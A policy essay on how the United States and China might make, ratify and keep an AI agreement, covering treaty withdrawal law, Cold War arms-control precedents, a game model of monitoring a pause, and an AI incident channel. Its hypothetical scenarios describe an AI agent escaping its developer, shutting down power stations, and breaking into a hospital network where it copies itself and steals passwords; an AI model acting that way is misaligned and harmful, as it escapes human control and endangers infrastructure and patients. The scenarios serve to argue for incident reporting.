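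Congress can try to make it harder for a president to leave a treaty. *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023) cites the law professors Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith, who argue that a president's authority to withdraw is "much less certain" if Congress has forbidden it, and that courts would then be more likely to rule on the dispute. Powell's reasoning in 1979 supports them. In December 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without an act of Congress or the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. But a weaker restriction has already failed. A 2019 law required the president to give Congress 120 days' notice before starting to leave the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights. Trump began the withdrawal in May 2020 without waiting, and the Justice Department later advised that the requirement was unconstitutional.

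Chinese law is stricter on paper. Under the 1990 law, China must leave a treaty by the same procedure it used to join, which for a ratified treaty means a decision by the Standing Committee. This requirement would hardly restrain Xi, but it would at least make the committee act formally.

Beijing has seen smaller reversals in AI as well. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) notes that the second round of the Geneva talks never reached the agenda after Trump returned to office in 2025. It also reports that Trump said chip controls "didn't come up" as he left Beijing in May 2026, then said the issue "did come up". The paper describes chips as the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity.

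### Washington's doubts about China

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They say American law would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Party would ensure that Chinese companies didn't, so China would catch up while the United States stopped advancing. They write that Beijing has long taken the benefits of trade agreements and used its power to escape the costs.

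Their evidence for this is thin. They cite an article about the decline of Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment, as evidence of the trade record, and they support the claim about cheating with analogies to Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and to the Soviet Union.

A trade deal from January 2020 supports the charge better. China promised Trump that over two years it would buy $200 billion more in American exports than it would have at 2017 levels. Chad Bown, a trade economist at the Peterson Institute in Washington, calculated that China bought about 57 per cent of the total it had promised, and none of the extra $200 billion. The pandemic explains some of the shortfall, but probably not all of it.

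Hong Kong is a more serious case, because China had consented as fully as it could. Cai records that the whole NPC, not just its Standing Committee, ratified the 1984 declaration in which China promised Britain to preserve Hong Kong's way of life for 50 years. In 2017 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman described the declaration as a historical document with no practical significance, and in 2021 Britain declared that China was in continuing breach of it. China replies that it has kept its promises and that Hong Kong is an internal matter.

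Beijing also disputes the general accusation. In a 2018 white paper, the government said it had fulfilled its World Trade Organization commitments and had cut its average tariff from 15.3 to 9.8 per cent. That year three scholars at the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, found that China had a reasonably good record of changing its practices after losing trade cases. China seems to keep precise obligations better than broad ones, particularly when an outside body can rule on them. A training cap with numerical limits and inspectors would therefore be more reliable than a promise of human control over weapons.

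China's 2023 foreign relations law will worry some senators. It commits China to fulfil its treaties in good faith, but adds that carrying them out "shall not undermine the sovereignty of the State, national security and public interests". Beijing could cite that sentence to keep inspectors out. Under international law, however, a state can't use its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty. The American statute on chemical weapons also lets the president refuse an inspection on security grounds.

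Dodge and Hochberg's argument about enforcement is stronger. Cai writes that China's executive often acts "without meaningful check", so nobody inside China could make the leadership comply. The legal blog Conflict of Laws reports that China's highest court has affirmed that treaties must be kept, but the court did so in an interpretation for civil and commercial cases. A Chinese judge is unlikely to order the army to open a data centre for inspection. American officials would have to rely on inspectors and spies to check whether China was complying.

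### Does a difficult ratification make a promise more credible?

Some legal scholars think the Article II treaty is no longer needed, because a congressional-executive agreement achieves the same thing more easily. Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, tested whether the two are equally durable. His data, which he describes on a Cambridge University Press blog, cover 7,966 agreements concluded between 1982 and 2012.

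He used *survival analysis*, a method that medical researchers use to compare how long patients live after different treatments. He counted an agreement as ended when it dropped out of *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's list of current agreements. Small yearly differences can add up. At hypothetical rates of 1 per cent of treaties and 2 per cent of executive agreements ending each year, 82 of every 100 treaties would remain after 20 years, but only 67 of every 100 executive agreements.

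Nyarko found that treaties last longer than executive agreements, even after he controlled for other differences between them. He attributes this to the political effort needed to win Senate consent, because a president who makes that effort shows that he takes the promise seriously. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, on Cambridge University Press's blog, he compares the treaty to a "pinky promise".

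Koremenos (2019) objects that duration doesn't measure how serious a commitment is. Governments sometimes want a short agreement, and one that expires on schedule after five years has worked as intended. A short agreement may well be the right design for AI, where the terms go out of date quickly. *Samsons or Methuselahs*, law professor Edward Swaine's reply to Nyarko, uses its title to draw a similar distinction between strength and long life.

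Presidents also choose which agreements to send to the Senate. If they pick the ones with broad and lasting support, those agreements would have survived longer whatever their legal form. Statistical controls can remove only the differences that researchers can measure. And few of the thousands of agreements in the data can have resembled a cap on a technology that both countries consider vital to their power.

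The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways for a leader to make a promise credible. He can *sink costs*, by giving up something now that he would not give up for a promise he meant to break, or *tie his hands*, by arranging to suffer later if he breaks it. Senate approval mostly sinks costs, because it shows Beijing that this president is serious but does little to stop the next one from leaving. A law against withdrawal would tie later presidents' hands more firmly, but senators who fear Chinese cheating will want a quick way out.

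A treaty's added credibility also has to outweigh its lower chance of approval. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI treaty has a 30 per cent chance of approval and, once approved, a 90 per cent chance of lasting ten years. A congressional-executive agreement on the same terms has a 50 per cent chance of approval and a 70 per cent chance of lasting that long. The overall chance of getting a lasting agreement is then 27 per cent with the treaty and 35 per cent with the congressional-executive agreement. The treaty would be the better choice only if its chance of approval rose above about 39 per cent.

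Seeking the Senate's consent would not have made the Iran deal more credible. In September 2015, 58 of the 100 senators voted to advance a resolution against it, and Obama had no prospect of winning the 67 votes needed for a treaty. If he had insisted on one, the deal that Trump later left would not have existed.

China's leaders don't face a difficult ratification vote, so they can't use one to show that they're serious. They would instead have to give up something they couldn't get back, for example by letting American inspectors into a large data centre before the Senate votes.

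## What could go wrong between signature and ratification?

After the two presidents signed an AI agreement, each government would know which limits were coming, but neither would have to obey them yet. Either could use the time to get ahead, or could hold back and find that the other had not. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow twice kept broadly to the limits of a signed but unratified arms treaty for years, though both times they argued bitterly over whether Moscow was cheating.

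### How far AI could move in 258 days

The Senate approved New START 258 days after the two presidents signed it, which is quick for a major treaty. A similar delay could matter for an AI agreement because AI models are improving quickly. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, measures their *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, estimated that a stricter version, with an 80 per cent success rate, was doubling every 4.2 months. A month later Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, put the doubling time at roughly four months.

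At four months, 258 days (about 8.5 months) is slightly more than two doublings:

2<sup>8.5/4</sup> ≈ 4.4

If the best models could do eight-hour tasks at signature, they could do 35-hour tasks by the ratification vote. Suppose the agreement required notice before the release of any model that could do a full day's work unaided. The negotiators would have had in mind the one or two best models in the world, but by the vote the clause might cover a dozen, and the best might have abilities nobody had discussed.

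The measure has serious limits. Most of METR's tasks involve software and have answers that a computer can check, so the results are weak evidence about abilities in biology or persuasion. METR said in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models had already reached that range. Danger also doesn't rise in proportion to the horizon. The growth rate may change too. If the horizon doubled every three months, it would grow about sevenfold in 258 days, but if it doubled every seven months, it would little more than double. A cap on training compute would become outdated more slowly than a threshold based on abilities. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, the cap would be about twice as loose by the vote.

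### A rush to finish first

There is good evidence that governments rush to finish weapons work before an arms limit takes effect. In July 1974 Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which would limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, from the spring of 1976. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes a period of intense testing before that date, with American explosions roughly two to seven times the limit. The director of Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, testified in 1987 that the last big tests had supplied the data for the MX and Trident II missile warheads and a new bomb. American officials assumed that the Soviet Union had done the same.

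We can only guess whether developers would rush to train AI models before a treaty took effect, because no two governments have signed a limit on training. But chip buyers do react to restrictions they expect. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Chinese internet companies had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared tighter American export controls.

A company with 100,000 H100 chips could perform about 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in the 258 days available, at the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier. That is nearly 900 times the ceiling in the MIRI draft. The draft allows people to keep using existing models, so the company could keep what it had trained.

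Negotiators could reduce the incentive to rush training before ratification by applying the ceiling to models trained after signature. Anyone who trained a model above the ceiling after that day would have to shelve it when the agreement entered into force. Inspectors would then need to know when each model was trained, and companies might backdate their records.

### Holding back alone

A president who wanted to show good faith might instead ask American companies to stop at the agreed ceiling as soon as he signed. China might not follow. In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped its nuclear tests and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined. Ronald Reagan declined, and Soviet testing resumed in February 1987. The halt seems to have put Moscow at little disadvantage, since van der Vink and Paine count 61 Soviet explosions and 62 American ones from 1984 to 1987.

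What a leader in AI would lose by halting would depend on how long it could halt and stay ahead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, models a follower that starts six months behind. Each month the follower advances through its own research and also closes 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap by learning from the leader. This learning supplies 81 per cent of its progress at first, but shrinks towards nothing as the gap narrows. If the leader halts, the follower therefore needs 12 months to make up the six-month lead.

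By these numbers, American companies that stopped when the agreement was signed would still be ahead after 258 days, but would lose their lead about three and a half months later. If the Senate took as long as it did over the Chemical Weapons Convention, they would lose it more than three years before the vote. The six- and 12-month figures are judgements from an AI Futures Project scenario, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure China's actual position.

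### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Gan's main interest is a pause that both countries keep. The gap in ability then stays the same, but each country goes on adding chips. He assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute makes research twice as fast. A country that starts cheating later therefore moves faster, and its rival has less time to notice and restart its own programme. Gan calls that time the *response window*. In his main example, the follower's window is simply the time it would need to catch up in secret:

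| Months into the pause | Response window, in months | Findings needed per month to deter cheating | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The last two columns come from a game in which each country decides whether to pause or advance secretly. Gan gives each country 2.5 points if both pause and 1 if both race. If one country advances secretly and isn't caught in time, it receives 3.2 points and the country that paused receives 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other country restarts and both receive 1 point, as they would if both had raced.

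Cheating therefore offers a possible gain of 2.2 points over racing, while keeping the agreement offers a certain 1.5. A country will comply if its chance of escaping detection is no more than 1.5/2.2, or 68 per cent. With *m* findings a month on average and a window of *w* months, the chance of escaping is *e*<sup>−*mw*</sup>, which gives the condition

*m* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) / *w* ≈ 0.383 / *w*

Each country must also be willing to accept the monitoring. Monitoring lowers its payoff by 27 × *m* points, and it gains only 1.5 points from the agreement, so it will accept at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. The monitoring needed to deter cheating reaches that limit at *w* ≈ 6.9 months, the *critical window*. The follower's window shrinks to that length at month 18.9. After that, enough inspection to deter cheating would take more points from each country than the agreement gives it.

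The date depends heavily on the inputs:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

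Gan stresses that these are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. He has no evidence for the values he assigns to survival and strategic control, and he fixes the leader's own window at 12 months. If that window also shrinks, cooperation could end at month 12.4. The game also treats being overtaken as decisive, yet in the same simulation, a leader that waited out a 36-month pause while the follower cheated would still reach the final stage of AI development first.

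The standard of deterrence is also low, since an attempt to cheat would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. By Gan's formulas, even the most monitoring both countries would pay for would leave a cheat with a 51 per cent chance of success at the start of the pause, which few senators would call effective verification.

The prediction that the window will shrink is more believable than any of the dates, because it follows from letting the number of chips grow while AI models stay the same. If an agreement also froze the number of chips, the window in this model would stop shrinking.

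Gan's result is discouraging for the wait before ratification, because his 18.9 months begin with monitoring already in place. If the two countries paused at signature but admitted inspectors only after ratification, a wait as long as New START's would use up 8.5 of those months. Without any monitoring, the game predicts that both countries will race. A voluntary pause would require each government to monitor the other well enough by its own means, as Washington and Moscow could during the Cold War with satellites and seismometers.

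### An incident or a failed vote

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a Chinese company before the agreement is ratified and starts shutting down American power stations. The two governments have agreed how to report such an event, but they are not yet bound to do so. Chinese officials hesitate to report it, and American officials wonder whether the shutdowns are deliberate. This scenario is conjecture, as no government is publicly known to have mistaken an AI accident for an attack.

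The history of arms control is evidence only of a broader danger, that events before ratification can defeat a treaty. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan six months after the signing of SALT II, the 1979 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, and the invasion ended the treaty's chances in the Senate. An AI incident could damage an AI treaty more directly, because opponents would cite Beijing's silence as proof that China could not be trusted. The two governments could lower this risk by opening the incident channel as soon as they sign the treaty, since the president can open it without Senate approval.

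A failed vote might also look like a decision to race, though the evidence for this is one man's impression. The Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986) quotes Ralph Earle, the last head of the American SALT II delegation, whose "subjective view" was that Moscow began hiding more data from its missile tests around 1981 because Washington had made clear that it would not ratify the treaty. He may be right, but Soviet engineers were also preparing new missiles that they had reason to conceal.

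Governments can easily misread why a treaty failed. Jimmy Carter withdrew the Threshold Test Ban from the Senate because he wanted to ban all nuclear tests, and his supporters feared that senators would attach conditions to the treaty that blocked a full ban. An observer in Moscow could have wrongly concluded that he wanted to test bigger bombs.

### What a signature already requires

Two articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets general rules for making and ending treaties, offer some protection between signature and ratification.

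Under Article 18, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose". This duty is much weaker than a duty to comply with the treaty, and it lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to join. Lawyers disagree about where the line falls, but a useful test is whether an act would leave the treaty with little to achieve once it was in force. By that test, a country would probably breach the duty if it moved a third of its chips to secret sites so that inspectors could never count them, but probably not if it carried out one more large training run.

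A president can easily end the legal duty that comes with signing a treaty. In May 2002 the Bush administration wrote to the United Nations that the United States did not intend to join the International Criminal Court, whose treaty Bill Clinton had signed, and therefore had no legal obligations from his signature. It is less clear whether a Senate defeat ends the duty. After the Senate voted against the comprehensive test ban treaty in 1999, the Clinton administration maintained that the United States was still bound as a signatory, which leading Republican senators disputed.

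Article 25 allows *provisional application*, which means some or all of a treaty can apply before it enters into force if the negotiating states agree. Unlike Article 18, this can require a government to carry out specific terms. Either state can end it by telling the other that it won't become a party, unless they agree otherwise.

The United States signed the Vienna Convention on 24 April 1970, but the Senate has still not consented to it, according to a State Department passage quoted in ASIL's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014), a guide for American judges. According to NOAA, the American oceans agency, the US government still generally accepts the convention as an authoritative statement of customary law, meaning rules that bind states because states follow them as law. China joined in 1997. Because only China is a party, the convention itself would not govern a treaty between the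 two countries, but the rule in Article 18 would almost certainly apply as custom. Provisional application would depend on what the two governments had agreed.

American presidents have used provisional application before. The United States and Cuba signed a maritime boundary treaty in 1977. The Senate never consented to it, but the two governments have applied it since 1978 through renewed exchanges of notes, despite half a century of hostility.

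The president could provisionally apply only the parts of an AI agreement that he can already carry out alone, such as reporting incidents, and not a cap on companies' training. Because provisional application creates a legal obligation, the arms control statute would also rule it out for a militarily significant limit on American forces. China's government would presumably need the Standing Committee's approval to apply terms that conflicted with Chinese law. Its leaders would also be unlikely to apply a cap that Washington couldn't apply in return.

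### SALT II, 1979 to 1986

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The treaty allowed each side 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 at the end of 1981, with lower ceilings for missiles that carried several warheads. Each side could introduce one new type of land-based missile. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside.

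The Federation of American Scientists notes that both states were still bound by the rule against defeating the treaty's purpose. Carter went further in 1980, announcing that the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev said much the same. In 1982 Reagan, who thought the treaty badly flawed, promised not to undercut it if Moscow showed equal restraint. The policy was popular in Congress, and in 1984 the Senate voted 82 to 17 to urge him to continue it (Los Angeles Times, 1985).

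The arrangement suited Moscow in one respect, because ratification would have required the Soviet Union to remove about 270 missile launchers and bombers and the United States to remove none, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks II (SALT II)*. A conservative critique, the Heritage Foundation's *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance*, later put Soviet forces at least 250 above the lower ceiling. The two numbers are similar, which suggests that Moscow had stopped the total from growing but had never made the required reductions.

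SALT II's more specific ceilings seem to have held. In *Statement on Soviet and United States Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, Reagan (1986) said that the number of Soviet launchers for multiple-warhead missiles had grown to within a few of the treaty's limits. But the number of Soviet ballistic-missile warheads had risen from about 7,000 to more than 9,000, because the treaty did not limit their total. A country observing a cap on training compute could similarly put its effort into better algorithms.

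The main dispute was over the Soviet SS-25 missile. Moscow had already declared the SS-24 as its one new type and said the SS-25 was only a modernised SS-13, a missile from the 1960s. Under the treaty, a missile counted as new if its length, diameter, launch weight or *throw-weight* (the load it can carry) changed by more than 5 per cent. American officials believed the SS-25 had 50 per cent more throw-weight than the SS-13. The Soviet chief of staff answered that the Americans had underestimated the old missile and overestimated the new one. Moscow wouldn't publish the figures, so Washington had to work from its own observations.

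A second dispute was over the data that missiles radioed to the ground during tests. The treaty let each side encode these signals unless doing so impeded verification. The Washington Post reports that American negotiators had recognised this as a judgement call, and the two governments disagreed. Reagan accused the Soviets of violations, but the Los Angeles Times (1986) doubted that the Soviet actions technically broke the treaty and thought them militarily minor.

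Reagan announced on 27 May 1986 that SALT II would no longer guide American decisions. The United States exceeded one of the treaty's limits on 28 November, a date recorded in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, by deploying its 131st bomber with cruise missiles. The treaty would have expired 11 months before that deployment even if both countries had ratified it.

### The Threshold Test Ban, 1974 to 1990

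The Threshold Test Ban took even longer to ratify. In 1976 each government announced that it would observe the 150-kiloton limit until ratification, according to FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. They had also agreed that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year would not count as violations.

Each side estimated the size of the other's explosions from their seismic waves. The Americans had worked out their formula mostly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The rock under the main Soviet sites weakened them less, so the same bomb looked bigger there. American scientists had known about the problem since 1965, when the Nevada formula put an 80-kiloton test in Alaska at 300 kilotons.

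The treaty's remedy was for the two governments to give each other the true size of two tests for each distinct testing area, so that both could correct their formulas. But this exchange was due only on ratification, and van der Vink and Paine report that it did not take place until June 1988. In the meantime, an American review panel had adopted only about half the correction that the seismic data supported, because it wanted to be sure of not missing a violation. This made legal tests look too large.

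From 1981, American officials repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Reagan repeated the charge in a 1987 directive while his government was still reviewing how it measured the tests. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that, with the best correction, the Soviet results are consistent with tests of 150 kilotons or less. They favoured tighter limits on testing and openly criticised Reagan and his successor, George H. W. Bush. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued instead that Soviet tests had gone well above the limit. Van der Vink and Paine's account is more convincing because it explains why the Americans would have seen violations even if Moscow had complied.

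A joint experiment in 1988 showed how uncertain the measurements could be. Soviet scientists watched the United States measure one of its own tests in Nevada with a cable buried near the bomb, the method Reagan preferred to seismic estimates. The cable gave 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent American violation, while the Soviet seismic reading was 140.

The two governments agreed on new verification rules in June 1990. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September, and it entered into force on 11 December, 16 years after Nixon and Brezhnev signed it. By then the two countries had carried out almost 500 underground explosions under the unratified limit.

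An AI agreement could have the same trouble if each side estimated the other's training from electricity use and satellite pictures. Negotiators could use provisional application to begin the calibration at signature. Each government would run an agreed job on a known number of its own chips while the other measured it from outside. This would not require a training cap or access to any company's models.

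## What informal arrangements could reduce the danger meanwhile?

Washington and Beijing could open a channel for discussing incidents, publish safety rules or delay a model's release without Senate approval. These steps could make accidents rarer and easier to tell apart from attacks, but they wouldn't reliably cap AI development.

In *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991), the political scientist Charles Lipson explained why governments often prefer informal agreements. They are quick to make and easy to change, need no ratification, and can stay secret. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, John F. Kennedy privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, which he would hardly have done in a treaty that the Senate had to debate.

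Governments that choose an informal arrangement over a treaty give up some reliability. In Lipson's account, a government publicly stakes its reputation on a treaty, so breaking one damages that reputation more than breaking an informal promise. Informal promises are also often vague enough that each side can remember the terms differently.

Informal arrangements can be made and changed quickly, which is valuable for AI. Two officials could agree in an afternoon to change the threshold for reporting an incident. Secrecy would protect details of software flaws, but a restraint that the other government can't see will not reassure it.

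### An incident channel

The channel that Trump and Xi announced in September is meant for cases when one country's AI accidentally causes harm in the other. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

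A telephone line would be only one part of the system. Someone at the AI company would also have to notice the problem and tell a government desk, which would have to decide whether to notify its foreign counterpart. The counterpart would then have to warn the victim and perhaps its own leaders. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst interviewed by VOA, said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents.

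California has such a rule in SB 53, a 2025 law that gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report most "critical safety incidents" to a state office. That is far too slow for an attack in progress, and the duty to report may also begin too late. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theft of a model's weights counts under the law only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A developer would know about the theft at once but might never learn what the thief did with the model.

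Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cyber incidents within hours, but it wrote those rules mainly for the victims of attacks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends a dedicated line from AI developers to the authorities and suggests that data centre operators watch for AI systems copying themselves without permission.

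Companies may keep quiet about incidents anyway. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". In October, outside investigators reported a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent seeking information from a map app. Tencent replied that the activity came from tests of other companies' models and that it had found no deliberate targeting. Since outsiders may notice an incident first, the channel should also let the victim's government send traffic records and ask the other government whether the activity came from its country.

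#### What to report, and how fast

The two governments would have to agree on a threshold for sending a notice. Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country could trigger one. That would catch incidents early but might produce many minor reports. Chan expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A threshold that high might delay the warning until after the damage had occurred.

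Gomez and colleagues designed a sorting system with three outcomes: escalate an incident for international coordination, send an alert, or discard it. Three kinds of event lead to escalation before anyone is hurt:

- a model helps someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- someone steals a model's weights;
- the developer loses control of a model.

One system for handling AI incidents borrows an idea from the World Health Organization, whose members must report even one case of smallpox. In a trial on ten incidents, some of them real, the system escalated five, sent alerts for two and discarded three. It worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI had an identifiable role, and less well for harm that built up slowly.

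One of the discarded cases involved military targeting. Gomez and colleagues' system follows the exemptions in existing law, though they do not propose a military exemption themselves. Washington and Beijing would have to decide whether a military AI accident belongs on this channel or on the separate crisis line that their armed forces are negotiating. Otherwise, the staff on each line could assume that the other was handling it.

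A sensible compromise would be for each country to send the other a routine notice within a day of any unauthorised entry into the other's networks, and to call immediately if lives were at risk. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

#### Staff and secrets

Each desk would need engineers who can read computer logs, interpreters, and a duty officer allowed to send a first notice without asking several agencies. Washington would also need a fast route to the president. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests adapting CRITIC, a system dating from 1959 that carries urgent security warnings from American agencies to top officials. The government would have to let contractors use it too, because they may be the first to see a dangerous capability.

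If an AI agent escaped, the first notice to the other side could be short. It would give the time of the escape, the internet addresses the agent was using, its original task and a way to block it. The other side wouldn't need the model's weights or details of its training.

The difficult case is an agent that gets in through a software flaw nobody else has discovered. The victim needs to know about the flaw to fix it, but telling a Chinese hospital would also tell Chinese intelligence, and American hospitals may run the same software. The American desk could send the blocking instructions immediately and describe the flaw once its own hospitals had a fix. Triolo thinks the channel's durability would depend on how well the two sides protect such sensitive information.

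#### A hospital break-in, hour by hour

Suppose an AI agent that an American company is testing escapes onto the internet and breaks into a hospital network in Chengdu at two in the morning local time.

| Hour | Without the channel | With the channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent takes over hospital servers to run copies of itself. | The same happens. |
| 2 | Patient records freeze, and the hospital turns ambulances away. | The same happens. |
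| 3 | A company engineer notices strange traffic. The company's lawyers want to know more before telling anyone. | The engineer notices the traffic. By law, the company has one hour to call the American desk. |
| 5 | Chinese investigators trace the attack to an American data centre. They can't tell whether an intelligence agency is behind it. | The American desk has sent the addresses and said that the government played no part. The hospital blocks the addresses. |
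| 9 | Beijing demands an explanation. The American embassy knows nothing and denies any American role. | The company shuts down the agent and sends a list of the passwords it stole. |
| 16 | The company finally tells Washington. The embassy's honest denial now looks like a lie. | Chinese engineers find a copy that the company missed and ask for help removing it. |
| 24 | A patient has died, and Chinese leaders are considering retaliation. | A patient has died. Beijing demands compensation and knows which company to blame. |

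In this example, the channel gives Chinese leaders a plausible explanation before they decide how to respond, though it does not save the patient. They couldn't be sure the explanation was true, because a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. Shutting the agent down would prove only that the Americans could control it. Handing over the list of stolen passwords would be better evidence, since an attacker would want to keep them.

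China could check each notice against the hospital's own records, but neither country could tell how many incidents the other had withheld.

### Political statements on military AI

Statements about human control address the separate danger that a machine's mistake starts or worsens a war. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a model for future understandings. It argues that Biden and Xi each had their own reasons for wanting humans to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The two governments negotiated when and where to say so, but neither made its policy depend on the other's.

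Statements of existing policy are easy to agree on, but they don't restrain a government that wants a different policy. They do help the other side's planners know what to expect, and they may discourage a later leader from changing the policy.

Vague statements achieve even less. On 20 November, a day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump announced that the two would create "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

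Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless their governments clearly define which decisions humans must make. He also sees a lack of concrete scenarios for how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Officers from both countries could write such scenarios together, such as one in which an AI system mistakes a satellite launch for a missile attack, and mark each point where a person has to step in.

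A statement on AI and nuclear weapons would need to name the person, the system and the action so that anyone could check it. For example, both governments could promise that no AI system will be able to transmit a launch order, and that two officers must confirm every missile warning against the original sensor data before it reaches the leader. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review partly did this by promising a human "in the loop" for actions critical to both informing and carrying out the president's decision. China could publish a comparable rule.

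Even then, neither side could see inside the other's command posts, but each could read the other's published rules, watch its exercises and ask for records after an accident. Promises about visible conduct would be easier to check. If both sides agreed to keep uncrewed aircraft at least five kilometres from each other's crewed warships, radar would show a violation whether a remote pilot or a computer was flying.

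Russia might join a statement promising human control of nuclear weapons. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met as a group for the first time during Trump's November trip and, according to KJZZ, agreed only to continue discussing how to reduce nuclear risks. Such a promise would be a fairly easy next step because none of the three countries would have to give up a weapon.

### Parallel domestic rules

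Each country can make accidents less likely by making its own AI safer, whatever the other does. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, calls this "AI safety in parallel". In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he says he thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now. He wants each government to adopt safeguards out of self-interest and use the dialogue to explain them to the other. Without those explanations, leaders will assume the other side has sacrificed safety to win the race.

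Sheehan writes that China has spent four years building the world's most extensive AI regulations, with mandatory registration and testing of models. This is contrary to what Trump told CBS News in November, that "China has no guardrails", according to Khaleej Times. The early rules were mostly about controlling information online, so they are weaker evidence that China is guarding against catastrophes. But in September 2025 a Chinese standards committee issued a safety framework that covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, the Asia Society notes.

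American rules are harder for Beijing to assess. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a powerful model before its release, so that security agencies can test its cyber abilities. Participation is voluntary and the test thresholds are classified. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) calls the result a secret licensing system in practice. It also describes a post in which China's state broadcaster demanded proof that American rules bind American companies. A published federal law would be much better proof than a classified test.

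Each side can also examine the other's products. Chinese companies release most of their leading models with downloadable weights, so American testers can run them on their own computers and look for missing safeguards. American developers keep the weights of their best models private, so China would have to rely more on published test reports.

Daniel Kokotajlo now thinks that domestic regulation should come before his Plan A deal, and he wants the United States to invite China to match its rules. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress. This is plausible while China is behind, but the effect would fade as the gap closed, as it does in Gan's simulation.

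One measure on Kokotajlo's list would make companies use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers and only 20 per cent for research. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses half of them for research. The rule would cut its research chips from 50,000 to 20,000. But if its total stock doubled every six months, it would have 50,000 research chips again after about eight months. For a longer slowdown, Congress would have to limit the number of research chips as well as their share.

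### Matching restraint

Under matching restraint, one government publicly takes a limited step and continues only if the other responds, whereas under parallel rules each side acts regardless of what the other does. The psychologist Charles Osgood set out this method for the Cold War in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). A government announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule, invites a response and keeps enough strength to defend itself if none comes. The aim is to weaken the belief that slowing down first is foolish.

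"We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, the Center for American Progress reports. A short, public offer to pause would be a fairly low-risk way to find out whether he is right about China.

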